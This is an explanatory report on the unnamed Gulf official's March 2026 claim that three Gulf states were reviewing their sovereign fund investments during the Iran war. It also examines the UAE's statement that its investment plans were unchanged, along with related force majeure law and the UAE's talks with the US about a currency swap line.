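# The Gulf review of sovereign fund investments in March 2026 and the UAE's statement that its plans were unchanged

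## The war, the Gulf funds and the promises they had made

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and the largest ones in the Gulf grew out of oil and gas income. According to Semafor, the biggest funds of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Kuwait together hold about $5 trillion. These four states are the largest economies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which also includes Bahrain and Oman. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the US-Israeli war against Iran, an unnamed Gulf official told Reuters that three of the four were reviewing how their funds invest, but did not say which three. The same report, by Mills, Uppal and Maccioni, included a statement from the UAE that its investment plans had not changed. Judging either statement requires knowing how much income these states lost to the war and which of their prewar promises were binding.

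### How income fell while prices rose

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day had gone through the strait, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). Oil became scarce, and futures for Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked in late April at more than 60 percent above their pre-war level, according to *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

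Oil revenue is price times quantity, so a price rise enriches a Gulf exporter only if it can still ship enough oil. With the price up 60 percent, a country needs to ship 62.5 percent of its old volume (1 divided by 1.6) to earn what it earned in peacetime. If it ships less, it earns less than before the war. The IMF described the early price rise as almost a doubling, which would lower the break-even point to about half the old volume.

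Access to export routes therefore mattered more than the oil price. Only Saudi Arabia and the UAE have working crude pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz, with 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day of available capacity by the IEA's estimate. Kuwait and Qatar depend on the strait for nearly all their oil exports. Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it can travel by ship, has no alternative route. In 2025, 93 percent of Qatar's LNG exports went through Hormuz, and an attack on 2 March damaged the plant that makes it. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost about 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity.

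The loss was very uneven, and some states' oil income may not have fallen much. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by EnterpriseAM, found that Saudi Arabia was moving 3 million barrels a day to the Red Sea by pipeline, about two-thirds of what it used to send through Hormuz, while the UAE rerouted about 1 million. The analysts expected higher prices to make up for lower volumes in countries that could reroute their oil. Data from the shipping tracker Kpler, also reported by EnterpriseAM, put the UAE's March revenue at $6.58 billion, only 2.6 percent below the year before. Goldman's analysts thought even the blockaded states' budgets looked better than expected, because the few barrels those states exported sold for so much.

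But those sums left out spending, which caused much of the strain. Governments had to pay for air defence and repairs while tourists and business travellers stayed away. Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital* cites a mid-April estimate by the research company Rystad Energy that repairs to the region's energy infrastructure alone would cost more than $25 billion. Gulf officials estimated tourism losses of up to $32 billion. According to Patterson, the war widened the budget deficits of Qatar and Saudi Arabia and shrank the UAE's surplus.

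### The war since March

A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a deal between the United States and Iran on 17 June. Ships returned faster than many analysts had predicted, and by 29 June Brent cost $72.51, about the same as just before the war, according to Axios' *Oil transit is rebounding* (2026). But the United States then accused Iran of attacking merchant ships and bombed dozens of Iranian targets, and on 8 July President Trump called the ceasefire "over", the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported.

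Oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz had reached about 9 million barrels a day by mid-July. They then swung between 3.7 and 6.4 million, according to Kpler data cited in *Hormuz limbo is now global oil’s top risk* (Bakr, 2026), which described the strait as "neither fully open nor fully closed". In September Iran said it had attacked more than a dozen vessels and widened the zone it forbids to shipping, and Brent passed $101 a barrel, according to *Oil prices flare to $100/barrel as Iran tightens grip on Hormuz* (L'Orient Today, 2026). Gulf producers still exported 15 million barrels of crude a day in October, more than 80 percent of the pre-war level, by moving cargo from ship to ship and using other routes. Exports of refined products recovered to only about half their pre-war level.

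No settlement is near. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal with Iran (The New Indian Express, *President Trump says US does not 'need a deal with Iran'*, 2026), and he moved his vice-president from the negotiations to domestic work. *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 8 December, describes a war in its tenth month "with no end in sight". Brent crude traded at around $95 a barrel in late November.

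### The funds and how money reaches them

Energy sales have historically provided between 50 and nearly 90 percent of Gulf governments' revenue. Broadly, the state's energy company sells oil or gas, and the treasury spends its share of the proceeds on salaries, subsidies and projects. In a good year, part of the surplus goes to the central bank, which keeps it in assets it can sell quickly, such as US Treasury bonds. Another part goes to a sovereign wealth fund, which can wait longer for returns and so buys private companies, property and infrastructure. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, adds that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar also use their funds to build industries other than oil and to gain influence abroad.

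Seven funds matter here:

- The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) invests for the government of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital emirate. It holds about $1.1 trillion and is the largest fund in the Gulf.
- Mubadala Investment Company, also Abu Dhabi's, is one of the region's most active buyers.
- L'imad, a new Abu Dhabi holding company, absorbed ADQ, an older state investor.
- MGX is a UAE vehicle for technology, with money in the AI developers OpenAI and xAI.
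- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) belongs to Saudi Arabia and holds about $925 billion. It is the main vehicle for Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to depend less on oil.
- The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invests Qatar's surpluses, which come largely from gas.
- The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) does the same for Kuwait's oil money.

ADIA and PIF account for about $2 trillion of the $5 trillion, and the other large funds hold the rest. These totals are rough. ADIA does not disclose its assets, so Invest with Abu Dhabi's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* cites an estimate of $1.1 trillion by the consultancy Global SWF. Patterson gives a range of $4 to $6 trillion for about a dozen Gulf funds.

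A government that runs short of money can draw on its fund in several ways. It can stop paying new money in, which outsiders are least likely to notice. It can also take the fund's earnings for the budget, have the fund sell some of its assets, or keep the money in the fund but change what it buys. Diego López, who runs Global SWF, told Semafor that governments might use ADIA and KIA to support their budgets, and that other funds might prop up airlines or finance domestic arms makers. Either course leaves less to invest abroad.

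A sovereign fund's holdings limit how fast it can raise cash. Treasury bonds can be sold the same day, but a stake in a private company may take months to sell, and a seller in a hurry gets a worse price. A fund with many private holdings therefore has good reason to meet a cash shortage by buying less before it sells anything. Governments can also borrow in the meantime, and Patterson mentions reported talks between the US Treasury and some Gulf governments about emergency dollars.

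### Four kinds of promise and action

News reports on Gulf money often mix very different kinds of sums. A pledge is a government's public promise to invest an announced amount over several years, usually with no binding contract. The largest pledges date from 2025, when three of the four states made them to the United States. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) lists $1.4 trillion from the UAE, $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia. The UAE's pledge was to run for ten years and Saudi Arabia's for four. Qatar's had no stated period, and the White House called it an "economic exchange", which could include purchases as well as investments. The Saudi figure included a $142 billion arms package.

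The UAE's pledge comes to $140 billion a year for the United States alone, and Saudi Arabia's to $150 billion. Each is more than the $119 billion that seven of the largest Gulf funds together invested worldwide in 2025, by Global SWF's estimate. Rachel Ziemba, a political risk adviser quoted by DW, said that at least some of the pledges "were more signals of intent". Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute pointed out that if Saudi Arabia bought more American weapons because of the war, that would fit its pledge.

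A pledge of this kind is the easiest to drop quietly because no company is waiting for a particular payment on a particular day. A government can let years pass, count arms and aircraft purchases towards the total, and never announce a change of plan. For the same reason, it risks little by repeating the pledge in a bad year.

A commitment, unlike a pledge, is a signed obligation to put money into a named company, fund or project. One example is PIF's part in the $55 billion agreement to buy the video game maker Electronic Arts, which Patterson puts at nearly $29 billion. A buyer that walks away from a signed deal risks a lawsuit and press coverage. It can lawfully leave only in the ways the contract allows. One is force majeure, a clause that suspends or ends duties when an event outside a party's control prevents performance. The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf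 countries to rethink investments* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several Gulf states had begun checking whether they could invoke such clauses. This mattered because they would not need force majeure to drop a pledge.

Trackers such as Global SWF count deployment, which is money invested in completed or announced deals. Hancock (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that the five biggest spenders in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, most of it in developed markets. A fund cannot drop an investment it has already paid for, but it can easily reduce or delay the next one, and outsiders will learn of this only when the quarterly counts are published. The counts also lag behind decisions, because a deal announced in April may have taken most of the winter to negotiate. High deployment in the first months of a war is therefore weak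 evidence of what a fund has decided since the war began.

Divestment is the sale of assets a fund already holds. PIF would be divesting, for example, if it sold part of its Electronic Arts stake to another investor. Divestment breaks no promise, but a large sale is hard to hide because it requires a buyer.

Some withdrawals do not fit neatly into any of these categories. In April Saudi Arabia withdrew a $200 million gift to the Metropolitan Opera in New York and confirmed that it would stop financing the LIV golf league after the 2026 season. Neither was a sale of assets, and both sums were very small compared with $600 billion. But both made news immediately because, in each case, a named recipient had been counting on the money.

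### How hard forecasters expected the war to hit

The table gives 2026 forecasts for growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), except for JPMorgan's figures, which show how far the bank lowered its 2026 forecast for growth outside the oil sector.

| State | JPMorgan, 2 March | Goldman Sachs, mid-March, long closure | World Bank, 8 April | IMF, April | Newest IMF estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
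| Saudi Arabia | cut of under 0.4 points | about −3% | +3.1% | +3.1% | −3.3% (October) |
| UAE | cut of 0.4 points | about −5% | +2.4% | +3.1% | −3.9% (October) |
| Qatar | cut of under 0.4 points | −14% | −5.7% | −8.6% | −14.5% (November) |
| Kuwait | cut of under 0.4 points | −14% | −6.4% | −0.6% | −16.7% (October) |

JPMorgan's cuts come from Reuters, which reported a cut of 0.3 points for the Gulf as a whole and named Bahrain and the UAE as the hardest hit. Goldman's column shows its severe case, with the strait blocked until the end of April. Its main forecast had the strait closed for most of March and every Gulf economy shrinking by 2 to 5 percent, according to Semafor's *Gulf economies projected to contract because of war* (2026). The World Bank figures come from Khaleej Times' *UAE can absorb spending pressure, recover quickly from short conflict* (2026). The IMF's April forecasts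 come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Leads Gulf Growth at 3.1%* and EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026).

The forecasts in the table differ mostly because they assume different lengths for the strait's closure. In April the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by less than 1 percent, while the World Bank expected it to shrink by more than 6 percent. By October the IMF had lowered its Kuwait forecast by 16.1 percentage points and assumed that the strait would only begin to reopen in March 2027. It then expected the Gulf economy as a whole to shrink by 4.8 percent (Nagraj, 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*). Goldman's severe case from March was close to the IMF's latest estimates for Qatar and Kuwait, and slightly more pessimistic than its estimate for the UAE.

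Real GDP, however, is measured at constant prices, so it reflects the fall in oil production but not the higher price of the oil that was sold. It therefore probably overstates the damage to oil revenue in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Higher prices helped Qatar less because so much of its gas went unsold. Its GDP was 15.7 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier and 11.8 percent lower in the third, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar’s 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026), although its economy outside oil and gas grew by about 3 percent in the first half.

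When the Gulf official spoke to Reuters on 11 March, JPMorgan had cut its forecasts by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the double-digit figures came later.

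## The unnamed official's account of a review

The Financial Times (FT) was the first to report a review, on 5 March, six days before Reuters. According to Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026), which relays the FT's reporting, a Gulf official said that three of the four states had jointly discussed the strain on their budgets and economies, but declined to name them. "A number of Gulf countries" had also begun an internal review of whether they could invoke force majeure in current contracts, and were reviewing current and future investment commitments. The official thought this could affect pledges to foreign states or companies, sports sponsorships, contracts with businesses and investors, and sales of holdings.

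The official called the review a precaution and attributed it to lower income from energy, tourism and aviation, and to higher defence spending. The figure of three countries refers only to the joint discussion. The official did not say how many countries were checking their contracts, so "a number of Gulf countries" could include Bahrain or Oman. The quoted remarks do not mention sovereign wealth funds, which appear only as background.

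The FT was more cautious than its source when it promoted the story on social media. In a post reproduced by The Express Tribune, the newspaper wrote that budget pressure "could cause" a review of overseas investments, while the official had said that reviews were under way. Reuters could not verify the story, and noted in *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains* that the FT had not disclosed the official's name or position.

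The official who spoke to Mills and colleagues of Reuters on 11 March said three of the four states were "all assessing future and current investments and sponsorships if this lasts long". A review of their sovereign wealth funds' investment strategies had "already started", and it might lead them to reverse pledges, sell assets or reconsider sponsorships. It covered holdings worldwide, not only those in the United States. As examples of what could be affected, Reuters cited the UAE's plan to invest up to $50 billion in Canada, a $30 billion Qatari development on Egypt's coast and Qatar Airways' sponsorship of Formula 1, but the official did not say any of these was under review.

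### Two reports, perhaps one source

The Reuters official made a stronger claim than the FT's official about who was reviewing what, applying the number three to the review itself and explicitly including the funds in it. Only the FT's official mentioned force majeure.

The two officials also described the contacts between governments differently. The FT's official spoke of joint discussions. The Reuters official said that high-level government representatives had talked but the funds had not, and that the assessments were not coordinated. Both accounts can be true, since ministers can discuss their budget problems together and then run separate reviews. Neither official described a coordinated withdrawal by three of the world's richest investors, which would be a much larger event than three finance ministries each looking for savings.

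Nobody outside the two newsrooms can know whether the officials were the same person. Both spoke of three of the four big economies, refused to name them and tied the review to the length of the war. Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump*, a Kosovan report that appears to draw on CNN, attributes to an official almost the same sentence about force majeure that the FT had printed, which adds to the suspicion that one person briefed several outlets. But two officials who attended the same meeting might also sound alike. It is safer to treat the Reuters report as a fuller account of the same claim than as independent confirmation of it.

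If the official counted correctly, at least three of the four states were reviewing their investments, including at least one of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Reuters also published the UAE's statement that its plans had not changed and a Saudi source's similar assurance about the Public Investment Fund. These statements are compatible with the official's account, because a government can review its investments and then leave them as they are.

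The economic outlook had also worsened by the time the official spoke to Reuters. JPMorgan had made only small cuts to its forecasts on 2 March, but on 5 March it lowered its non-oil growth forecast by 1.2 percentage points for the Gulf and 2.3 points for the UAE, as Al Sayegh, Maccioni and colleagues reported for Reuters the next day.

### What force majeure can excuse

Under English law, a party can invoke force majeure only if the contract contains a clause providing for it, according to DWF's *Beyond boilerplate* (2026). In the UAE, too, the wording of the clause largely determines which events count and whether a duty is suspended or ends, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates contractual protections amid Middle East turmoil* (2026). War often counts, but lawyers told Energy Intelligence (2026) that some contracts in conflict zones exclude it because the parties have agreed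 in advance which of them bears that risk.

Under English law, a party invoking a force majeure clause must show that the event caused its failure to perform and left it no alternative, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must also give notice as the contract prescribes, or it may lose the defence. Withers' *Force majeure and the Iran conflict* notes that many clauses only suspend duties or extend deadlines, and that some let a party terminate after a set period such as 30, 60 or 90 days.

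QatarEnergy, the state gas company, had a comparatively simple case for declaring force majeure, because the attack on its plant had stopped production on 2 March and its tankers could not safely pass through the strait. It made the declaration on 4 March. On 24 March it extended the declaration to some long-term contracts, including those with customers in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and China, according to Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts* (2026). A valid declaration frees a seller from the usual penalties for non-delivery, as Squire Patton Boggs' *LNG supply disruption* points out. The contract remains in force, typically with the same duration and pricing formula.

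A missed investment payment is much harder to excuse. Suppose a Gulf fund has signed a contract to pay $500 million into an American data centre partnership on 1 June. A closed strait does not prevent the bank transfer, and although the war may have cut the state's income, the fund can sell Treasury bonds or the state can borrow. According to Mondaq's *Force majeure in the age of the Iran conflict*, a party that can still perform at a higher cost will struggle to claim force majeure, and the cost of replacement capital is one example. Many force majeure clauses also exclude payments altogether.

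A fund might have a better chance with hardship, a separate doctrine for duties that unforeseen events have made extremely burdensome. Qatari law provides for it, as K&L Gates' *Geopolitical Uncertainty in the Gulf* (2026) explains, but English law does not recognise it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Force majeure, frustration and hardship* (2026). The outcome could therefore depend on which governing law the parties chose years earlier.

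The check that the FT's official described probably had more promise for sponsorship and construction contracts than for big acquisitions, where the prospects were poor. A sponsor might be excused if a race in the Gulf could not take place, or a builder if missiles had hit the site. A Reuters commentary, *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, considered whether Gulf investors could leave Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros Discovery or the purchase of Electronic Arts. It concluded that a nearly finished deal is extremely hard to escape, as Elon Musk found when he bought Twitter.

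Force majeure has almost no bearing on a non-binding pledge, because the pledge creates no duty to be excused from. According to the same commentary, only a minority of the 2025 pledges to the United States came with specific contracts at the time.

The force majeure declarations that followed in March fit this pattern. The New Arab's *US-Israel war on Iran could force Gulf states to review overseas investments* (2026) reports that Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister, predicted to the FT that all the Gulf's exporters would have to declare force majeure. By 26 March, the main companies to have declared it were QatarEnergy, Bahrain's Bapco Energies and Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, according to Hadef & Partners' *Force majeure has been invoked in a number of energy contracts* (2026). All three are energy suppliers, and none was trying to get out of an investment.

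### "If this lasts long"

The Reuters official's condition probably means that the three states were already working out what they would do in a long war, since the official went on to say that a review had already started. Read alone, the condition could also mean that they would assess their investments only if the war dragged on. The FT's official also attached a condition, saying that the review mattered especially if the war and its costs continued "at the same pace".

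The official also told Reuters, "Once the war is over, we will see the balance sheet", and said that governments would work out how to cover their losses only then. The official claimed that a review existed, but did not say that anyone had decided to sell an asset or cancel a pledge.

This makes the account hard to test. The war was long, which met the first condition, but it had not ended by December, so the final accounting was not yet due. A government that had announced no cuts by then could still have been doing what the official described, and a fund that slowed its investments might have done so for reasons unrelated to any review. Jahangir Aka, an adviser whom Mills and colleagues interviewed, expected governments to slow new commitments and delay sending money abroad before they sold anything.

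Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute was skeptical of the review. He told DW that most of the funds were healthy and that he did not expect the war, at that stage, to have a big effect on their overseas strategies. He based this on the states' finances and did not claim to know what their governments had discussed.

### Why an official might have spoken

Reuters said the official was not named because the matter was sensitive. Anonymity meant that the remarks were not tied to a particular government and that any of the four states could disown them. The official's reasons for speaking can only be inferred.

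Many commentators took the leak as a message to Washington. investingLive's *Gulf states could review overseas investments* (2026) said the leak was certainly meant to make the United States either subsidise Gulf defences or seek peace. It offered no evidence, and also speculated that Iran might be behind the leaks.

There is better evidence that Gulf governments had a grievance. Officials from two Gulf countries complained that the United States had not adequately warned them of the attack on Iran and had ignored their advice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gulf allies complain U.S. didn’t notify them of Iran attacks* (2026). An adviser to a Gulf government told the FT that the prospect of a review had caught the White House's attention. This suggests that people in Gulf governments saw the effect, but it does not prove that they intended it.

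Later in March the warnings became more open. DW reported that on 17 March Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, said households in almost every economy would feel it if the region turned to its own defence and began "pulling investments". Then Politico quoted a source as saying that Gulf states had warned they were "a couple weeks away from having to repatriate tens of billions of dollars" from the United States. AlterNet's *Trump admin 'really freaked out' by hundreds of billions* describes the source as someone familiar with White House conversations, while Raw Story's *Trump admin 'freaked out' as Iran war threatens to pull plug* says it was a former administration official. If the source was right, Gulf governments did raise the subject with Washington. But "having to" suggests a shortage of cash as much as a threat, and the remark came about two weeks after the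 Reuters interview.

*Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of March, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait were privately urging Trump to continue the war, while Qatar favoured diplomacy. Any three of these four states include at least two that wanted the war to go on, which is a serious problem for the idea that the three states in the official's account were jointly pressing Trump to end it. Their views may have changed since early March, when they were still complaining about the attack. They may also have wanted something other than peace, such as help with air defence.

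A threat to withdraw existing investments would also have been weak. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* argues that a withdrawal would hurt the Gulf funds more than the American economy. The Gulf states hold only 2 to 3 percent of US Treasury securities, compared with Japan's 13 percent. Withholding new money would cost the funds less and would affect pledges that Trump had presented as a personal achievement.

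Budget strain, the reason the official gave, requires the fewest assumptions. Governments that lose income while their defence costs rise have an obvious reason to review their spending commitments, and quietly telling journalists about the review might prepare partners for delays. The Reuters commentary took losses to be the main reason for the review and suggested that governments could also use it to express irritation with Washington. That is the most plausible reading, although the official's remarks support only the budget motive.

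### How the story hardened

IBTimes UK cautioned that an internal review is not a withdrawal, but other outlets were less careful. The Siasat Daily presented the review as a possible withdrawal in its headline, *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget*, and Samaa TV wrote in *Gulf states may review investment in US* that three economies were "weighing withdrawal". DW narrowed the FT's story to investments in the United States, although the official had spoken of foreign states and companies in general.

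Reports also differed on the number of states. Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni's *Financial Times* (2026) said all four held the joint discussions. The Circuit's *Gulf states review sovereign wealth funds amid Iran conflict* gave the number as "at least three" and called the reviews formal, which the official had not. Telegrafi named Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar in its headline, although the article said CNN could not confirm which countries were involved. Those three had made the large pledges to Trump in 2025, which may explain the mistake.

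Months later, a post on X claimed that Kuwait would follow the UAE and Saudi Arabia in withdrawing its assets from British and American banks. DigitEYE India's *Is Kuwait really withdrawing assets from US and UK banks* found no credible report of such a withdrawal by any of the three countries and rated the claim false. By then, more than 1.3 million people had viewed the post.

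## The United Arab Emirates: a public statement of no change

The UAE's government was the only one of the four to answer Reuters on the record on 11 March. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the country's economic strategies helped it absorb geopolitical and economic pressure, and that "there is no change to investment plans or long-term economic priorities". Mills and colleagues quoted two sentences from the ministry and reported no further explanation.

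### What the ministry did and did not say

A foreign ministry is an unusual source for an answer about sovereign wealth funds. ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, while the ministry is federal. Abu Dhabi's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs approves investment policy and oversees the emirate's investment companies, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting*. The ministry probably had Abu Dhabi's approval to speak, since the emirate's ruler is also the UAE's president. But it was addressing foreign readers, and no fund gave the assurance in its own name.

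The ministry did not say whether "investment plans" meant the funds' budgets, the $1.4 trillion pledge to the United States or projects inside the UAE. It gave no amount or date that anyone could check later.

The ministry also did not comment on whether a review was under way, the main claim in the Reuters story. It did not mention sponsorships, although the official had, and Mubadala sponsors several professional tennis events. It made no promise about how much the UAE would invest each year. The UAE could put $60 billion into the United States in one year and $220 billion in another and still average the $140 billion a year that its pledge implies. The ministry also did not rule out selling assets, which large funds do in normal times to pay for new purchases.

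And it spoke only of the present, while the official's concern was a long war.

### Which three states?

The official's count allows four combinations:

| States reviewing their investments | State outside the review |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar | Kuwait |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Kuwait | Qatar |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait | UAE |
| UAE, Qatar, Kuwait | Saudi Arabia |

Every combination includes Saudi Arabia or the UAE, and two include both. So if the official was right, a review was under way in at least one of the two states from which Reuters had received assurances of continuity that day.

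The ministry's statement is weak evidence that the UAE was the state outside the review, and Reuters did not report that it was. Suppose that, before anyone commented, each of the four states was equally likely to be the exception, which gives a 75 percent chance that the UAE was reviewing. Suppose also that a government with no review is twice as likely to offer reassurance as a government with one. The UAE's statement would then lower the chance from 75 to 60 percent. But if the Saudi source's assurance counts in the same way, the chance rises to 67 percent, because only one of the two countries can be the exception.

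These inputs are invented, and others are defensible. Someone who thinks Qatar and Kuwait must have been reviewing their investments, because the blockade hit them hardest, has only two combinations left, with either Saudi Arabia or the UAE as the third state. The official did not indicate which.

The ministry's statement could be true even if the UAE was one of the three. Finance officials might have been asking each fund which payments were coming due, which it could postpone and what it could sell without a large loss, while the old plans stayed in force. The sentences Reuters printed from the statement don't include an outright denial of the review. That is only weak evidence that the UAE took part, because governments often refuse to discuss internal deliberations.

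### The money to absorb a shock

The ministry's claim that the UAE could absorb the pressure was credible. Two days earlier, The National (2026) reported that S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, put the UAE's government debt at about 27 percent of GDP and expected budget surpluses averaging 2.6 percent of GDP until 2029. Arab News' *S&P affirms UAE sovereign credit ratings at AA/A-1+ amid regional tensions* (2026) reported that S&P also estimated the UAE's public assets, minus debts, at 184 percent of GDP. But S&P assumed that the war would recede after a few weeks.

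The public finances held up even though the war did not recede. In May a second agency, Fitch, expected the UAE's real GDP to shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026 and Dubai's by nearly 7 percent, yet it forecast a budget surplus of 4.5 percent of GDP, according to Arab News' *Fitch affirms UAE’s ‘AA-’ rating with stable outlook*. Fitch expected Abu Dhabi to earn more from exports than the agency had forecast before the war, because the emirate could send more oil by pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and sell it at a price that Fitch thought would average $87 a barrel. In June S&P calculated that if oil production stopped completely, which it thought extremely unlikely, the budget would stay in surplus for about six months even without spending cuts, Aletihad (2026) reported.

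By September S&P had lowered its estimate of net public assets to about 147 percent of GDP, according to Gulf News' *Dirham peg, high reserves and resilient banking system reinforce UAE stability*. The ratio also moves with market prices and GDP, so the fall does not show that the funds sold assets. GDP forecasts differed widely. S&P expected Abu Dhabi's economy to grow by 4.3 percent in 2026, according to Aletihad (2026), while the IMF forecast in October that the UAE's economy as a whole would shrink by 3.9 percent. Abu Dhabi is the largest part of that economy, so the two forecasts are unlikely to both be right.

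Abu Dhabi owns most of the UAE's sovereign wealth. Fitch estimated the emirate's net foreign assets, mostly ADIA's, at 291 percent of its GDP at the end of 2025, compared with a median of 45.4 percent for governments with the same rating. It expected war-related borrowing to raise Abu Dhabi's debt from 19.5 to 25.3 percent of GDP in 2026. Borrowing can let a government pay war-related costs without changing its investments, so the forecast is consistent with the ministry's statement.

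### The reasons to offer reassurance

The UAE needed to reassure people because much of its economy outside oil depends on foreign companies and workers who can move elsewhere. When JPMorgan cut its forecasts for non-oil growth in the GCC states for a second time, in early March, it cut the UAE's the most. By May Iran had fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the country, and although defences intercepted most of them, the attacks damaged its reputation for safety. News that the state was bringing home money it had invested abroad might have persuaded more people to leave.

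On 19 March, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, wrote to the US-UAE Business Council that the $1.4 trillion pledge would "stay on track with plans to accelerate deployment and funding" (Combs, 2026, *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge*). He went further than the foreign ministry had eight days earlier by naming a particular pledge and saying the UAE planned to speed it up. His message, which also appeared as *UAE-US economic partnership is built to last* (Al Otaiba), listed Disney, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon among the partners that "have not flinched".

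On 1 April, Otaiba told more than 600 business leaders that partners who "stuck with us will see stronger commitments" (AmCham Abu Dhabi, 2026). Having offered investment as a reward for loyalty, the UAE could not easily announce that it was considering investing less.

The UAE also wanted American technology and protection. It is building an AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and the first 500 megawatts were due by the end of 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). American companies are partners in the project, and the US government controls exports of the advanced chips the campus needs. Iran's attacks also made American military support more valuable. Talk of withdrawing money from the United States could have put both the technology and the military support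 at risk.

The UAE therefore had good reasons to say that nothing had changed whether or not it was conducting a review, which makes the statement less informative. The two-to-one ratio in the calculation above may overstate the evidence that the UAE was the exception.

### Dollars from Washington

In April it emerged that the UAE was talking to the United States about a currency swap line, an arrangement through which one central bank can obtain another country's currency. Under the usual procedure, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* explains, the UAE's central bank would exchange dirhams for dollars at the current exchange rate and lend the dollars to local banks. It would later reverse the exchange at the original rate and pay interest.

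The dirham is pegged to the dollar. To defend the peg, the central bank must be able to supply dollars to people who want to exchange their dirhams, and the blockade had reduced the oil sales that bring dollars in. MEED's *Trump confirms UAE currency swap talks* describes the UAE's approach as a precaution to protect the peg and the country's position as a financial centre.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 19 April that Khaled Mohamed Balama, the governor of the UAE's central bank, had raised the idea in Washington the week before with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the newspaper, the Emiratis had avoided the worst economic effects but might still need a lifeline, and they had made no formal request (Mijares Torres, 2026, *UAE in talks with U.S. for possible financial lifeline, WSJ says*). They also reportedly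 warned that a shortage of dollars might force them to use yuan or other currencies (Ma, 2026, *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*).

President Trump then confirmed that his administration was considering a swap. Otaiba responded that any suggestion the UAE needed outside financial backing "misreads the facts", according to The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says* (2026). He cited more than $2 trillion in sovereign investments and more than $300 billion in central bank reserves.

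On 22 April Bessent told senators that a swap line would benefit both countries and that numerous others had "also requested them" (Lawder, 2026, *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines*). His "also" suggests that the UAE had already requested one. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's trade minister, confirmed the talks on 4 May and said they were "not about bailing out" (Maccioni, 2026, *UAE says it is discussing currency swap line with US*). Asked whether the UAE had secured the line, he said it was still "under discussion" (AFP, 2026, *UAE minister says swap line with US 'under discussion'*).

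The UAE therefore did seek access to dollars, but it is unclear whether it obtained a swap line. In late October, the Council on Foreign Relations tracker cited Argentina's $20 billion line as its example of a swap from the US Treasury, and its explanatory text did not mention one for the UAE. That is weak evidence that none existed, because the text is not a complete list.

Some observers thought the UAE mainly wanted status. Ziad Daoud, an economist at Bloomberg Economics, called the approach "a call for confidence, not a call for help" and said the UAE wanted to join the central banks that have standing lines with the Federal Reserve. Al Zeyoudi called them an "elite group" of five. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) also gave politics more weight than finances.

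Semafor's *Questions swirl over UAE currency swap* (2026) points out, however, that the administration cannot force the Federal Reserve to approve a swap. It was instead considering a line from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, according to Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps's *What swap, Gulf?* (2026). Argentina's line came from the same fund, so a similar one would not have put the UAE in the elite group.

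An immediate shortage of dollars does not explain the request well either. A swap line as large as Argentina's would have added less than 7 percent to reserves of $300 billion. The UAE could also, in theory, turn its US Treasury bonds into dollars through an existing Federal Reserve facility, according to The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work* (2026). On 8 April, a week before the Washington meetings, its central bank agreed to a five-year swap line with Bahrain worth 20 billion dirhams, or about $5.4 billion, according to the Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE and CBB Sign AED 20 billion AED/BHD Currency Swap Agreement* (2026).

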